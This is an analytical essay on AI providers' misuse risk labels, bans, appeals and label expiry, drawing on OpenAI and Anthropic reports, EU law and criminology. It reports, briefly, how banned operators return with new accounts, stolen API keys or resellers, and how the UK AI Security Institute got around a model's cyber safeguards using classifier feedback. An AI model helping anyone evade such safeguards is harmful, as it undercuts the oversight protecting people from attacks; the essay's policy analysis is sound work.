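AI companies have also found that some users continue their activity after being banned. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted a Russian influence operation called "Stop News", which published propaganda through fake news sites. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the operators returned to ChatGPT with new accounts, this time to write scripts and prompts that appeared to be for other companies' video generators. The same document describes a Chinese influence operation that kept part of its network running on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts.

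OpenAI also linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025 to a group whose ChatGPT accounts it had banned the year before. The ban may have pushed the group to Claude, but the group could have been using both models all along. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation.

Some attackers don't need accounts of their own. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political organizations for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. The attacker switched between keys so the requests blended in with the rightful owners' requests. Banning the attacker would have achieved little, and any risk label based on the traffic would have applied to the victims of the theft.

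Others buy access from resellers. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers that get around this with large networks of fraudulent accounts. One group that offered cheap access to Claude secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Turning to a reseller after a ban can therefore harm users, including security testers who were banned by mistake.

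These cases show that a ban doesn't reliably stop an organized group. The Tumbler Ridge shooter, who wasn't part of one, also got around a ban with a second account. The companies' reports can't show how often bans succeed, because they cover people the companies caught and feature the most notable examples. Someone who gave up after losing an account while trying to write a first phishing email would never appear in them.

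### Lawful questions that people stop asking

Self-censorship is harder to measure because unasked questions leave no record. The best-known evidence concerns government surveillance. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency became public. Reading such articles is lawful, so Penney interpreted the fall as a chilling effect, meaning that people avoided legitimate activity because they feared being watched.

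Interest in terrorism changes with the news, so some of the fall in traffic might have happened anyway. Traffic totals also can't show why readers stayed away, or whether they read about the subject elsewhere. And people may fear an intelligence agency much more than they fear losing a ChatGPT account.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether people avoid discussing lawful subjects with chatbots after a warning, but the Facebook results are indirect evidence that they might. In the first week after a deletion, people wrote 4.6 fewer comments and posts, but had only 0.12 fewer comments hidden or deleted. Facebook would therefore have left up about 97% of what they stopped writing. They may have feared another penalty, or just been annoyed enough to spend less time on Facebook, but the drop was mostly temporary either way.

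The effect could be stronger with AI because the conversations are private. People who comment in public already expect strangers to read what they write, but someone who asks a chatbot about an addiction or an embarrassing symptom may not have thought about who else might see it until they learn from a warning that the provider checks conversations. On the other hand, nobody else sees the warning, so the user has no public embarrassment to resent.

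Self-censorship could also make a warning look more effective than it was. Suppose a provider mistakenly warns 1,000 security testers who each make 100 lawful dual-use requests a month, and its monitors flag 5% of those requests. If each tester then makes only 80 requests a month, the provider would record 1,000 fewer flags a month. But it would have prevented no misuse, and the testers would be making 20,000 fewer lawful requests. A provider that also counted ordinary security requests would notice the drop, but it would have to ask the testers whether they had given up on the questions or taken them to another company.

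## Whether a labeled user can contest the label

A security tester who gets a warning by mistake can put up with it, take the work to another company's model or ask the provider to withdraw the warning. Asking is the only option that could correct the mistake and tell the provider about it. The Twitter survey on fairness suggests that a better process would do little to reduce misuse, so the main reason to offer appeals is to correct errors.

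Contestability is a person's ability to learn of a label, answer it, have it reviewed and have its effects undone. For the tester, it would require:

- notice that the provider has labeled or restricted the account
- reasons specific enough to answer, such as "requests for phishing emails in the second week of March"
- a chance to answer, for example by sending the hospital's contract
- independent review by someone who did not make the first decision and has the power to change it
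- repair of the consequences, which may take more than removing the label

A process can include several of these elements and still fail. Michigan's fraud questionnaires let people respond but didn't explain why they were suspected. Google heard the San Francisco father's explanation but gave no reason for rejecting it.

### The routes OpenAI and Anthropic provide

OpenAI lets users appeal warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, usually through a link in the email that announces the decision. That email is supposed to give the reason. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, however, says only that the company "may" notify users with details and reasons. If an appeal succeeds, OpenAI promises to reverse the action.

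Users banned by Anthropic can appeal through a form, which they reach by logging in to the banned account. Users can contest a warning by email, and members of an organization whose access Anthropic has paused can click a button to request a review. Anthropic lists general grounds for a ban, such as repeated violations of its usage policy or signing up from an unsupported country, but doesn't promise to tell users which conversation led to the ban. It also says replies are taking longer than normal.

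The table compares these routes with what users can do about milder or less visible measures.

| Measure | Notice | Reasons | Chance to answer | Independent review | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI warning, suspension or closure | Usually by email | In the notice | Appeal link | OpenAI reviews its own decision | Action reversed if the appeal succeeds |
| OpenAI extra safety check | On screen | General | Support | None described | None described |
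| OpenAI "higher risk" label | No promise | No promise | No dedicated route | None described | None described |
| OpenAI temporary cyber limit on the API | Error code | General | Support | None described | Early return of access possible |
| OpenAI block on a safety identifier | Sent to the business | Not promised to the end user | Only through the business | None described | OpenAI can't currently lift the block |
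| Anthropic ban | At login | General | Appeal form | Anthropic reviews its own decision | Ban overturned if the appeal succeeds |

Neither company promises that a new reviewer will look at the case. Users have a clear way to appeal a ban, but almost no clear way to appeal a lasting label without one. OpenAI has not published a way for users to find out whether Astra's stricter boundary applies to their account, or to appeal that assessment directly. It does count limits on access as enforcement actions, which users can appeal, so the tester could try to appeal on that basis. But the tester would first have to work out that the refusals came from a label and not from the model's normal behavior.

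In June 2026 OpenAI told users that an account's recent history could trigger extra checks on every request, and that a thumbs-down would not immediately remove them. By late July it had deleted that explanation, though it still told users to contact Support if it repeatedly blocked a harmless request. Account-level checks did not necessarily end, since OpenAI described similar measures for Astra in September. But a tester who read only the later version would not learn that a morning of security work might explain a delay in an unrelated request, such as one for an invoice.

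In November 2026, OpenAI still could not unblock a blocked safety identifier. Suppose the tester's security firm confirms that the phishing email was part of the hospital job. The firm could get around OpenAI's mistake by giving the tester a new identifier, but it would risk losing its own access.

OpenAI's temporary limits on API models with strong cyber capabilities are easier to reverse. OpenAI tells customers to contact Support if they need access back before the seven-day period ends. Support has to answer quickly for this to help, because a tester with three days to examine the hospital's servers could persuade Support and still get access back too late to do the work.

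Two users of OpenAI's developer forum describe appeals that failed without a useful explanation. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer received a warning after working on a tool to export customers' account records from the developer's own software. The appeal described the project, but OpenAI's answer did not identify the request or the rule that caused the warning. A later reply in the thread called the suggestion for clearer information useful but gave no timeline.

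The other case, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, comes from a recruiter who pasted résumés into ChatGPT to screen candidates for offensive security jobs. OpenAI closed the account and rejected the appeal with a standard message saying it would not consider another. The recruiter suspects that nobody read the appeal. Outsiders can't check either story, but this one is plausible, especially since Anthropic's classifiers have wrongly flagged résumés too. If OpenAI had given even a short reason, such as "text describing attacks on computer networks", the recruiter could have explained the misunderstanding in a sentence.

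A successful appeal may not undo all the damage. OpenAI doesn't say whether the flags that led to a reversed decision still count toward the next review. If they do, the tester could receive the same label again after one more phishing drill.

Compensation is also unlikely. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let consumers take disputes to their local courts, but require disputes over commercial use to be heard in San Francisco. As far as the law allows, the terms also exclude commercial users' lost profits and limit OpenAI's liability to them to the greater of $100 and what they paid in the previous 12 months. A freelance tester who paid $20 a month and lost a $6,000 contract could recover at most $240 under those terms.

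### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The figures below come from four editions of its transparency page: Anthropic (February 2025), Anthropic (August 2025), Anthropic (January 2026) and Anthropic (July 2026). The last two columns are calculated from the company's rounded totals.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
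|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans. Its detection may have become less accurate as it expanded, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes. The mix of bans may also have changed. In both 2025 editions, Anthropic described the bans as a response to violations of its usage policy, while the 2026 editions also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. A ban for signing up in an unsupported country doesn't show how well Anthropic detects misuse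 such as phishing.

The 10.6% of appeals that succeeded may differ from the share of bans that were wrong, because it depends on who appeals and how well Anthropic reviews the appeals. Suppose 80,000 of the 398,000 appeals came from people Anthropic had banned by mistake. If reviewers restored half of those accounts and 0.6% of the others, they would overturn about 42,000 bans, as Anthropic did, but the true error rate among the appealed bans would be 20%. If reviewers instead restored many correctly banned accounts out of leniency, the true rate would be below 10.6%.

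The 3.5% figure is even less informative about errors, because people can accept a ban, miss the notice or give up without saying whether the ban was fair. It also may not be the exact share of bans appealed, since some appeals could concern bans from an earlier period.

When a company bans accounts by the million, the bans that nobody appeals are probably wrong less often than the appealed ones, though the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. A reseller with 10,000 fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, and people who know they broke the rules may not bother. But some wrongly banned people may not appeal either. A harmless person who used Claude twice might just switch to ChatGPT. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones seem to have been, about 1.2 million of them would be mistakes. If only 1% were wrong, that would still be about 110,000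 accounts.

Anthropic could get a much better estimate by reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans. With 2,000 cases, it could easily distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 10%, provided the reviewers were accurate. It should divide the sample by the reason for the ban, so that millions of region violations don't hide a high error rate among security testers.

Appeals also can't make up for an inaccurate classifier if few people file them. If wrongly banned users appealed at the average rate of 3.5%, a perfect review process would still leave more than 96% of the mistaken bans in place.

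Other companies overturn a larger share of the decisions that users challenge. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large online services in the EU reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals. Many of these complaints concerned a single post or product listing, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic is too strict. The wide range suggests that success rates depend as much on the type of decision and the company's habits as on the company's accuracy.

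### Automated decisions under European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives users in the European Union rights that don't depend on a company's appeal policy. It generally protects them from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

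The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, applied this rule to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the company to show her the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions.

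If the court had accepted that argument, the company that understood the score would have had no duty to explain it to the woman, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't have the details. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court as noting that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

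An AI provider usually both scores the user and restricts the account, so it can't blame a separate decision-maker the way a credit scorer might blame a lender. The closest parallel to the lender is the hospital tester's security firm. If OpenAI blocked the tester's identifier and the firm then ended the tester's contract, OpenAI and the firm could each say that the other had made the important decision. The SCHUFA ruling would help the tester argue that OpenAI owed an explanation as well as the firm.

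In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her little more than that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must explain which personal data it used and how, clearly enough for the person to understand and challenge the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It might be more useful to explain how different data would have changed the outcome.

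For example, the provider might tell the tester, "We would not have restricted your account without the nine requests for phishing emails." The tester could answer that much more easily than a mathematical explanation.

The court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person can see. A country can't make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from the right of access. An Austrian court had ruled in the woman's favor in October 2019, but she was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

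No court appears to have applied these rulings to a misuse risk score. A judge would first have to decide whether the score's effect on the user was significant enough. A short delay almost certainly wouldn't qualify, but a ban that costs a freelancer most of their income might. The €10 phone contract suggests that the sum can be small, but the CJEU was not deciding where the threshold lies.

OpenAI says people review some accounts, which could take those decisions outside Article 22. But a court might treat the review as a formality if the reviewer spends ten seconds approving whatever the classifier recommends. The provider could also cite a passage in the GDPR's preamble that mentions fraud prevention and the security of a service as purposes for automated decisions, but that passage covers decisions that a law expressly authorizes, with safeguards for the person affected.

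Dun & Bradstreet wanted to protect a commercial secret, whereas an AI provider would argue that an explanation could help someone commit a crime. Courts might give that argument more weight, but sending the withheld information to an authority still seems a sensible way to test it.

### Reasons, complaints and outside reviewers under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' information to give specific reasons when they restrict someone for illegal content or for breaking their terms. Online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, must run a free internal complaints system and can't decide complaints by automation alone. Their users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the company.

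These rules fit a deleted Facebook post better than a private conversation with an AI model. They are also written for users who have broken a rule, but OpenAI may treat an account as higher risk because of a pattern of requests that were each permitted. No court seems to have decided whether the provider must then give a statement of reasons.

The companies accept that parts of their services fall under the act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, its catalog of user-made GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI tells users of these services that they can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through its complaints system. The list does not include Codex or the API, where the tester probably does much of the work. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers some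 features of Claude.ai but does not identify them.

The EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce wider risks from the service, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that ChatGPT's search function has about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU.

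But a duty to assess risks across a service doesn't give users a right to appeal. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the case for designation rested on search, and that it is unclear whether the chat function will ever be designated separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to examine the chat function anyway, as a system related to search. If so, that examination could cover mistaken account restrictions, but a tester couldn't use it to get an account back.

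A bigger practical problem for the outside bodies is getting the content they need to review, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) documents. The Centre is one of the certified bodies and handles disputes about six social platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but not about ChatGPT or Claude. Between June 2025 and March 2026 it received more than 14,000 requests from people with suspended accounts, of which over 5,000 were within its scope. It could review the relevant content in fewer than 150 of those cases because the platforms seldom supplied it. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it reviewed.

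When a platform doesn't send the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe rules for the user by default. Its decisions aren't binding, so a user can win by default and remain suspended. These default wins also make outside appeals look more successful than they are. Maynard found that 85.5% of outside disputes in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. At Appeals Centre Europe, 88% of disputes of all types went against the platform over its reporting year, but only 59% did when its staff saw the content.

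Users have had some success contesting platform decisions. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the reviewers found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok told them it had carried out their decision. The reviewers needed to see only one post in that case, but they might need to see weeks of conversations to judge a misuse risk label.

### The American model for disputing a credit report

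The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but its Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people detailed rights over their credit files. Suppose a bank denies a woman a car loan because her file shows an unpaid debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The bank must tell her that it used a credit report and name the agency that supplied it. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute the debt.

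The agency normally has 30 days to investigate. If it can't verify the debt, it must correct or delete the entry. If it keeps the entry, she can add a short statement giving her side. If it makes a correction, she can ask it to notify employers that received the report in the past two years and most others that received it in the past six months.

This comes close to providing all five parts of contestability, and it is particularly strong on repair. A similar rule would help a tester whose mistaken label had reached three other AI companies. Review is weaker, because credit agencies often investigate by asking the lender that reported the debt whether its record is right, and the lender may just look at the same mistaken entry. Michigan's investigators had much the same problem when they accepted the computer's averaged wages.

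The US Fair Credit Reporting Act probably doesn't cover a misuse risk score that a provider keeps for its own use. The act applies mainly to agencies that supply reports for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters, and it excludes a company's reports of its own dealings with a customer. It might apply if AI companies set up a shared database of risky users and employers consulted it, but nobody appears to have tested that in court.

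### Whether reasons help attackers

The main objection to giving reasons is that attackers can use them to learn how to avoid detection. An extortionist with 50 accounts could send a slightly different request from each and compare the explanations. If the provider identified the exact message that triggered each label, the extortionist would soon know which wordings avoided one. The UK's AI Security Institute had live feedback from the classifiers when it got around GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. Its results don't isolate the effect of the feedback, but they are a good reason to take the objection seriously.

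Providers already give attackers some information whenever they block an answer, and they can choose how much detail to add. The tester needs to know that the provider restricted the account because of phishing requests in a certain week and how long the restriction will last, but not that the threshold is 12 flags a month or which phrases the classifier detects. An extortionist who has been asking for phishing emails would learn little from being told the reason and duration, except that the provider has noticed.

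Even minimal notice can alert a dangerous user, as the ban in the Tumbler Ridge case did. A provider investigating someone who may be planning an attack could reasonably delay notice. OpenAI's European terms already allow it to close an account without advance warning when continued access could cause damage. But a delay should have a time limit. Otherwise, the provider could use the exception for every ordinary security tester whose work worries it.

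A reviewer with full access could check the evidence that the provider hides from the user. The CJEU took this approach to trade secrets. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a security-cleared lawyer sees secret evidence on a person's behalf but generally can't discuss it with that person afterward. The weakness is that the user may not know which evidence to send. If the tester doesn't know that the phishing drill caused the label, they may send a reference from an employer instead of the hospital's contract. So the tester needs to be given a general reason for the label, even though the reviewer needs to see all the evidence.

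Appeals Centre Europe's experience shows that companies must be required to give reviewers full access to the relevant material. An AI provider might refuse to share conversations to protect privacy, but a user who appeals can agree to let a reviewer read them. Some conversations will be missing, especially for businesses whose arrangements limit what OpenAI stores. If the customer agreed, the provider could at least keep the messages that led to a serious restriction.

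The number of appeals is manageable. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals to Anthropic at ten minutes each would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 full-time reviewers working for six months. Outside reviewers would need to see only some of them. Sending them 1% of the unsuccessful appeals would mean about 3,600 cases.

Identity checks could prevent an attacker from collecting dozens of explanations. The provider could give everyone the general reason but share more detail only with people who verify their identity, and refuse to give one person explanations for several accounts. Criminals can buy stolen identities, so this would raise their costs without stopping the most determined ones. Innocent users might also object to the checks. Someone who lost an account after asking about drugs or suicide, for example, might not want to link their passport to that conversation.

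These replies are strongest together. The objection justifies keeping thresholds and detection methods secret from users, and sometimes delaying notice, but it is a poor argument for hiding an ordinary "higher risk" label indefinitely. It is also no reason to withhold the evidence from a trusted reviewer.

Providers also need some protection from people who file large numbers of hopeless complaints. OpenAI can penalize users who misuse its appeals process. By Maynard's count, very large services in the EU issued about 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube issued more than 1.5 million of them. A user who doesn't know why they were labeled can't easily tell whether their appeal is unfounded, so these penalties are much fairer when the provider has given a reason.

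### Trusted access instead of an appeal

OpenAI invites some flagged users to apply for trusted access. Approval might help the hospital's tester more than a successful appeal, because removing the risk label would only restore the standard safeguards, and the tester would still get little help with exploits. An application also lets OpenAI check the tester's identity and intended use before another phishing drill causes trouble.

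But OpenAI can reject an applicant who did nothing wrong, and some harmless users, like the virologist in Taiwan, can't apply at all. OpenAI hasn't said whether approval clears earlier flags, or whether a "higher risk" label counts against an application. If the label does count, the tester could lose both the standard treatment and the chance of better treatment because of one mistake.

Trusted access also doesn't correct the record. If OpenAI approved the tester but kept the old flags as examples of misuse, its next classifier could make the same mistake with someone else. Many people who need an appeal, such as the developer with the export tool and the recruiter with the résumés, also have no reason to join a program for security professionals.

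## Whether risk labels should expire

Few banned users appeal, so appeals alone are unlikely to correct most mistakes. An expiry date ends a mistaken label even if the user never complains or finds out about it. But it ends correct labels too, so a provider has to decide how long a label should last and what should prolong it.

### How long current labels last

A provider could end the label on the hospital tester's account in four ways, or keep it forever.

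| Kind | When the label ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | After a set time, whatever the user does | OpenAI's limit on access to its specialist cyber models |
| Rolling expiry | After a set period without new flags | OpenAI's extra checks on whole accounts |
| Gradual decay | When a falling score drops below a threshold | Scores for suspicious internet addresses |
| Expiry on review | When a reviewer finds no reason to keep it | Violence flags in US veterans' hospitals |
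| Permanence | Never | OpenAI's block on a safety identifier |

The limit on cyber models lasts seven days, during which OpenAI reviews the activity. OpenAI's general API rules also set a seven-day period, but it is a warning period.

The extra checks on accounts have no set length. In June 2026, OpenAI told users that the checks would end once their recent activity no longer met its criteria and a temporary period had passed, but that new risky activity could extend that period. Similarly, Anthropic may apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, then remove the filters after "a period of no or few violations", according to its *Our Approach to User Safety*.

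The block on a safety identifier is permanent because OpenAI can't currently reverse it. The company doesn't appear to have published how long Astra's "higher risk" label lasts.

Veterans' hospitals have long had to review violence flags at least every two years. A rule like this needs a default for missed reviews. If the label stays until someone reviews it, a backlog can make it permanent.

Gradual decay is common in computer security, where defenders share "indicators of compromise", such as the address of a server that spread malware. These go out of date because attackers move on once the owners clean up their servers. Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed a model that lowers an indicator's score over time. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) gives a formula:

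score = base score × (1 − (t / τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the elapsed time, τ is the time at which the score reaches zero, and δ is the speed of decay. Suppose the tester's account starts with a score of 80 that reaches zero after 60 days, and the provider treats anything above 50 as "higher risk". The label would last about 3 days with δ = 3, 22 days with δ = 1 and 43 days with δ = 1/3. The shape of the curve can therefore affect how long the label lasts more than the official end date does.

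A server's old risk score is wrong after a cleanup because the attacker is gone, but an AI account usually still belongs to the same person. The closest parallel to the cleaned-up server is a stolen account that its owner has recovered, since the provider then has little reason to keep a label based on what the thief did.

Different kinds of evidence can also fade at different speeds. In *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that do financial work, an isolated weak signal drops to the lowest risk band after one quiet turn, while signs of "structural drifts" never fade. *OpenClaw PRISM* (2026), a security system for AI agents that use tools, gives every risk entry an expiry time. Both systems track an agent's sessions, so their settings can't be used to decide how many weeks a person's label should last.

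### How false flags prolong a rolling label

A rolling risk label ends only after a set number of days in a row without a flag. It can last much longer than that, even for a harmless user, because each false flag restarts the count.

The user gets through k clean days with probability (1 − p)^k, so they need 1 / (1 − p)^k attempts on average. An attempt ends at the first flag or after k clean days, and lasts (1 − (1 − p)^k) / p days on average. Multiplying the two gives:

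expected length = ((1 − p)^−k − 1) / p days

With k = 7 and p = 0.05, the user needs about 1.4 attempts of 6 days each, or 8.6 days in total. With p = 0.20, they need about 4.8 attempts of 4 days each, or 18.8 days. The table gives the expected length for other hypothetical values.

| Daily chance of a false flag | 7 clean days needed | 14 clean days needed | 30 clean days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
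| 1% | 7.3 days | 15 days | 35 days |
| 5% | 8.6 days | 21 days | 73 days |
| 10% | 10.9 days | 34 days | 226 days |
| 20% | 18.8 days | 109 days | 11 years |

If OpenAI's wider monitoring of higher-risk accounts raised the daily chance of a false flag from 5% to 20%, a seven-day label would last more than twice as long and a 30-day label would become practically permanent, even if the user's behavior didn't change.

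In the earlier example of a self-confirming label, the tester's flags rose from five a month to 16. If those flags fell at random, the tester would wait about 14 days for a week without flags at the lower rate and 99 days at the higher one. Real flags would probably cluster. A tester flagged every day of a three-week phishing drill would lose the label after four weeks if the next job raised no flags.

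A provider could avoid much of this by counting only flags that its standard monitors would also have raised. It could also tolerate a few flags, as Anthropic's wording allows. A harmless user with a 5% chance of being flagged each day has a 21% chance of getting through 30 days without a flag, but an 81% chance of getting no more than two. Limiting how long the label can last would help people who are flagged more often. If it ended after 30 days unless a person renewed it, the tester wouldn't have to wait for a week with unusually few flags.

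### How quickly old evidence loses its value

The case for expiry is that old evidence predicts less than new evidence, mistaken labels otherwise persist, and people behave better if they can earn a clean record.

The best evidence that records predict less as they age comes from criminology. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used the records of more than 88,000 people first arrested as adults in New York State in 1980. They focused on those who were 16, 18 or 20 at the time and calculated the chance of a new arrest in each later year among people who had not been rearrested before that year. They also found when this risk fell to that of the general population of the same age.

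| First arrest | Age 16 | Age 18 | Age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

The general population includes people with several arrests, so matching it is a fairly low standard. When the two risks met, both were around 10% a year. People who had never been arrested had a risk below 3% even at 16, when it was highest. For those first arrested at 18, it took 4.8 years after a property crime and 8 years after a violent one before Blumstein and Nakamura could be confident that the risk was within five percentage points of the never-arrested group's. After 20 years it was still slightly higher.

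These times are probably too short, because someone who seemed clean in New York may have been arrested in New Jersey. The National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), the researchers' own summary, also notes that 1980 was a peak year for crime. Still, the decline in risk is well established. In a New Jersey study that Blumstein and Nakamura cite, only 3.3% of felons who had stayed out of crime for ten years were convicted again in the next ten.

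Among people who have not reoffended, the risk of reoffending falls over time partly because those most likely to reoffend do so early and leave the group. This would happen even if nobody changed, and an employer or AI provider can still learn something from how long a person has gone without reoffending.

AI providers could decide when a risk label should expire by plotting how often labeled accounts have a new confirmed violation in each month since the last one, and comparing them with similar unlabeled accounts. They shouldn't copy the number of years used for criminal records. A phishing campaign may last a few weeks, so three months without a violation could be much stronger evidence that misuse of an AI account has stopped than that a burglar has stopped stealing. A flag also becomes less useful when the provider replaces the classifier that raised it with a more accurate one.

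Without such data, choosing a period is guesswork. Blumstein and Nakamura found that employers and regulators often used seven years, perhaps because five seemed too short and ten too long.

However, old evidence can remain useful for a long time. US credit agencies have to remove a bankruptcy from a person's file after ten years. The economist David Musto reported in 2004 that when this happened, people's credit scores jumped and banks gave them more credit. Later, they fell behind on their payments more often than their scores would have predicted if the bankruptcy had still counted. The law may still be justified because it gives people a fresh start, but it deprives lenders of information that is still useful after a decade.

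### Mistakes that nobody asks to correct

Expiry shortens correct and mistaken labels alike, so it does the most good where many labels are wrong. In the hypothetical example with a precision of 0.8%, shortening labels from 60 days to 30 would lift restrictions a month earlier for about 100,000 harmless users, but it would also do so for 800 misusers. After the independent second review, the same change would benefit only 1,000 harmless users, along with 720 misusers.

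Expiry should also be automatic. In 2020 the legal scholars J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr published a study of expungement in Michigan, where people could ask a judge to hide an old conviction from the public. Only 6.5% of those who qualified got an expungement within five years. An AI user who has to discover a label, find the right form and argue for the label's removal may be even less likely to try.

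But expiry can't replace appeals, because even a seven-day limit could cost the tester the hospital contract before it ends.

### Whether the chance of a clean record changes behavior

Prescott and Starr also found that within a year of an expungement, people's wages were more than 22% higher than expected from their earlier wage trend, mostly because people with little or no work found jobs. Only 7.1% were arrested again within five years.

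The low arrest rate among people whose records were expunged shows that clearing records in this way was not obviously dangerous. It doesn't show that expungement prevented crime, because these people had already waited at least five years, applied, and persuaded a judge. Their wages could also have risen partly because they applied just as they started looking seriously for work.

Later evidence on jobs is less encouraging. Amanda Agan, who led the Boston study of minor charges, reported in 2024 with a different team that removing an existing record did not improve people's work outcomes on average. They thought a record might do early damage that is hard to reverse. This fits the Texas results, where people who avoided a felony record in the first place earned much more.

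The exception was work through gig platforms, which often require a background check but no interview or résumé. AI accounts are more like gig platforms, because removing a label would immediately restore the help it had blocked, though it wouldn't bring back clients who had left in the meantime.

None of these studies measured whether the prospect of a clean record made people behave better beforehand. That is plausible, but only for people who know about the label and how to lose it.

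### Strikes on YouTube and Facebook

Social media companies are usually clearer than AI providers about how long penalties last. YouTube gives most first offenders a warning, and later violations lead to strikes that each expire after 90 days. The first strike stops a creator from posting for a week and the second for two weeks. YouTube removes a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. When Meta revised its penalties in 2023, strikes on Facebook lasted for a year, but most people faced broad restrictions on posting only from the seventh strike.

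In both systems, the label lasts longer than the penalty. A YouTube creator can post again after a week but has a strong reason to be careful for the remaining 12 weeks or so that the label lasts.

YouTube said in 2019 that 94% of people who received a first strike never got a second. Meta said in 2023 that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break its rules again in the following 60 days. The two figures cover different people and periods, so we can't use them to judge which system works better. Many of these users might have stopped breaking the rules anyway, or given up posting.

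The companies don't appear to have published the figures that would help them choose how long a label should last. Meta's number covers only the first two months of a 12-month strike, so it doesn't show whether someone who has behaved well for six months is still a greater risk than other users.

### Attackers who can wait

If a risk label expires only after seven days without flagged activity, an attacker who knows the rule can stop for a week, while a security tester who owes a hospital a report by Friday often can't. The rule could therefore clear patient attackers sooner than busy professionals.

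A longer period doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose a second review leaves 720 misusers and 1,000 harmless users with a label. Each month, the monitors flag half of the active misusers and 5% of the harmless users. In the first case, all the misusers stay active. In the second, 72 of them do nothing suspicious until the label ends. The table shows the share of accounts belonging to misusers among those that have not yet been flagged.

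| Months without a flag | All misusers active | One in ten waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 42% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 10% |
| 12 | 0.03% | 12% |

If all misusers stay active, a year without a flag is excellent evidence that a user is harmless. If some of them wait for their labels to expire, the share of misusers among unflagged users stops falling after about six months and then rises slightly, because false flags keep removing harmless users from that group while the waiting misusers stay in it. Extending the required clean period from six months to 12 would then only make more harmless users restart it.

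A group that wants to extort a hospital this month may not want to wait until spring for a risk label to expire. But an attacker who can open another account in ten minutes doesn't need to wait, so even a permanent label may do little to stop them. The label mainly affects people who want to keep their existing accounts.

The risk of rare but catastrophic misuse is a better reason to keep a label for a long time. If someone seriously tried to make a dangerous virus, a provider might reasonably keep the label for many years, even if another attempt was very unlikely. That would justify refusing to help the person with dangerous biology, but not giving them slower service on unrelated work such as spreadsheets.

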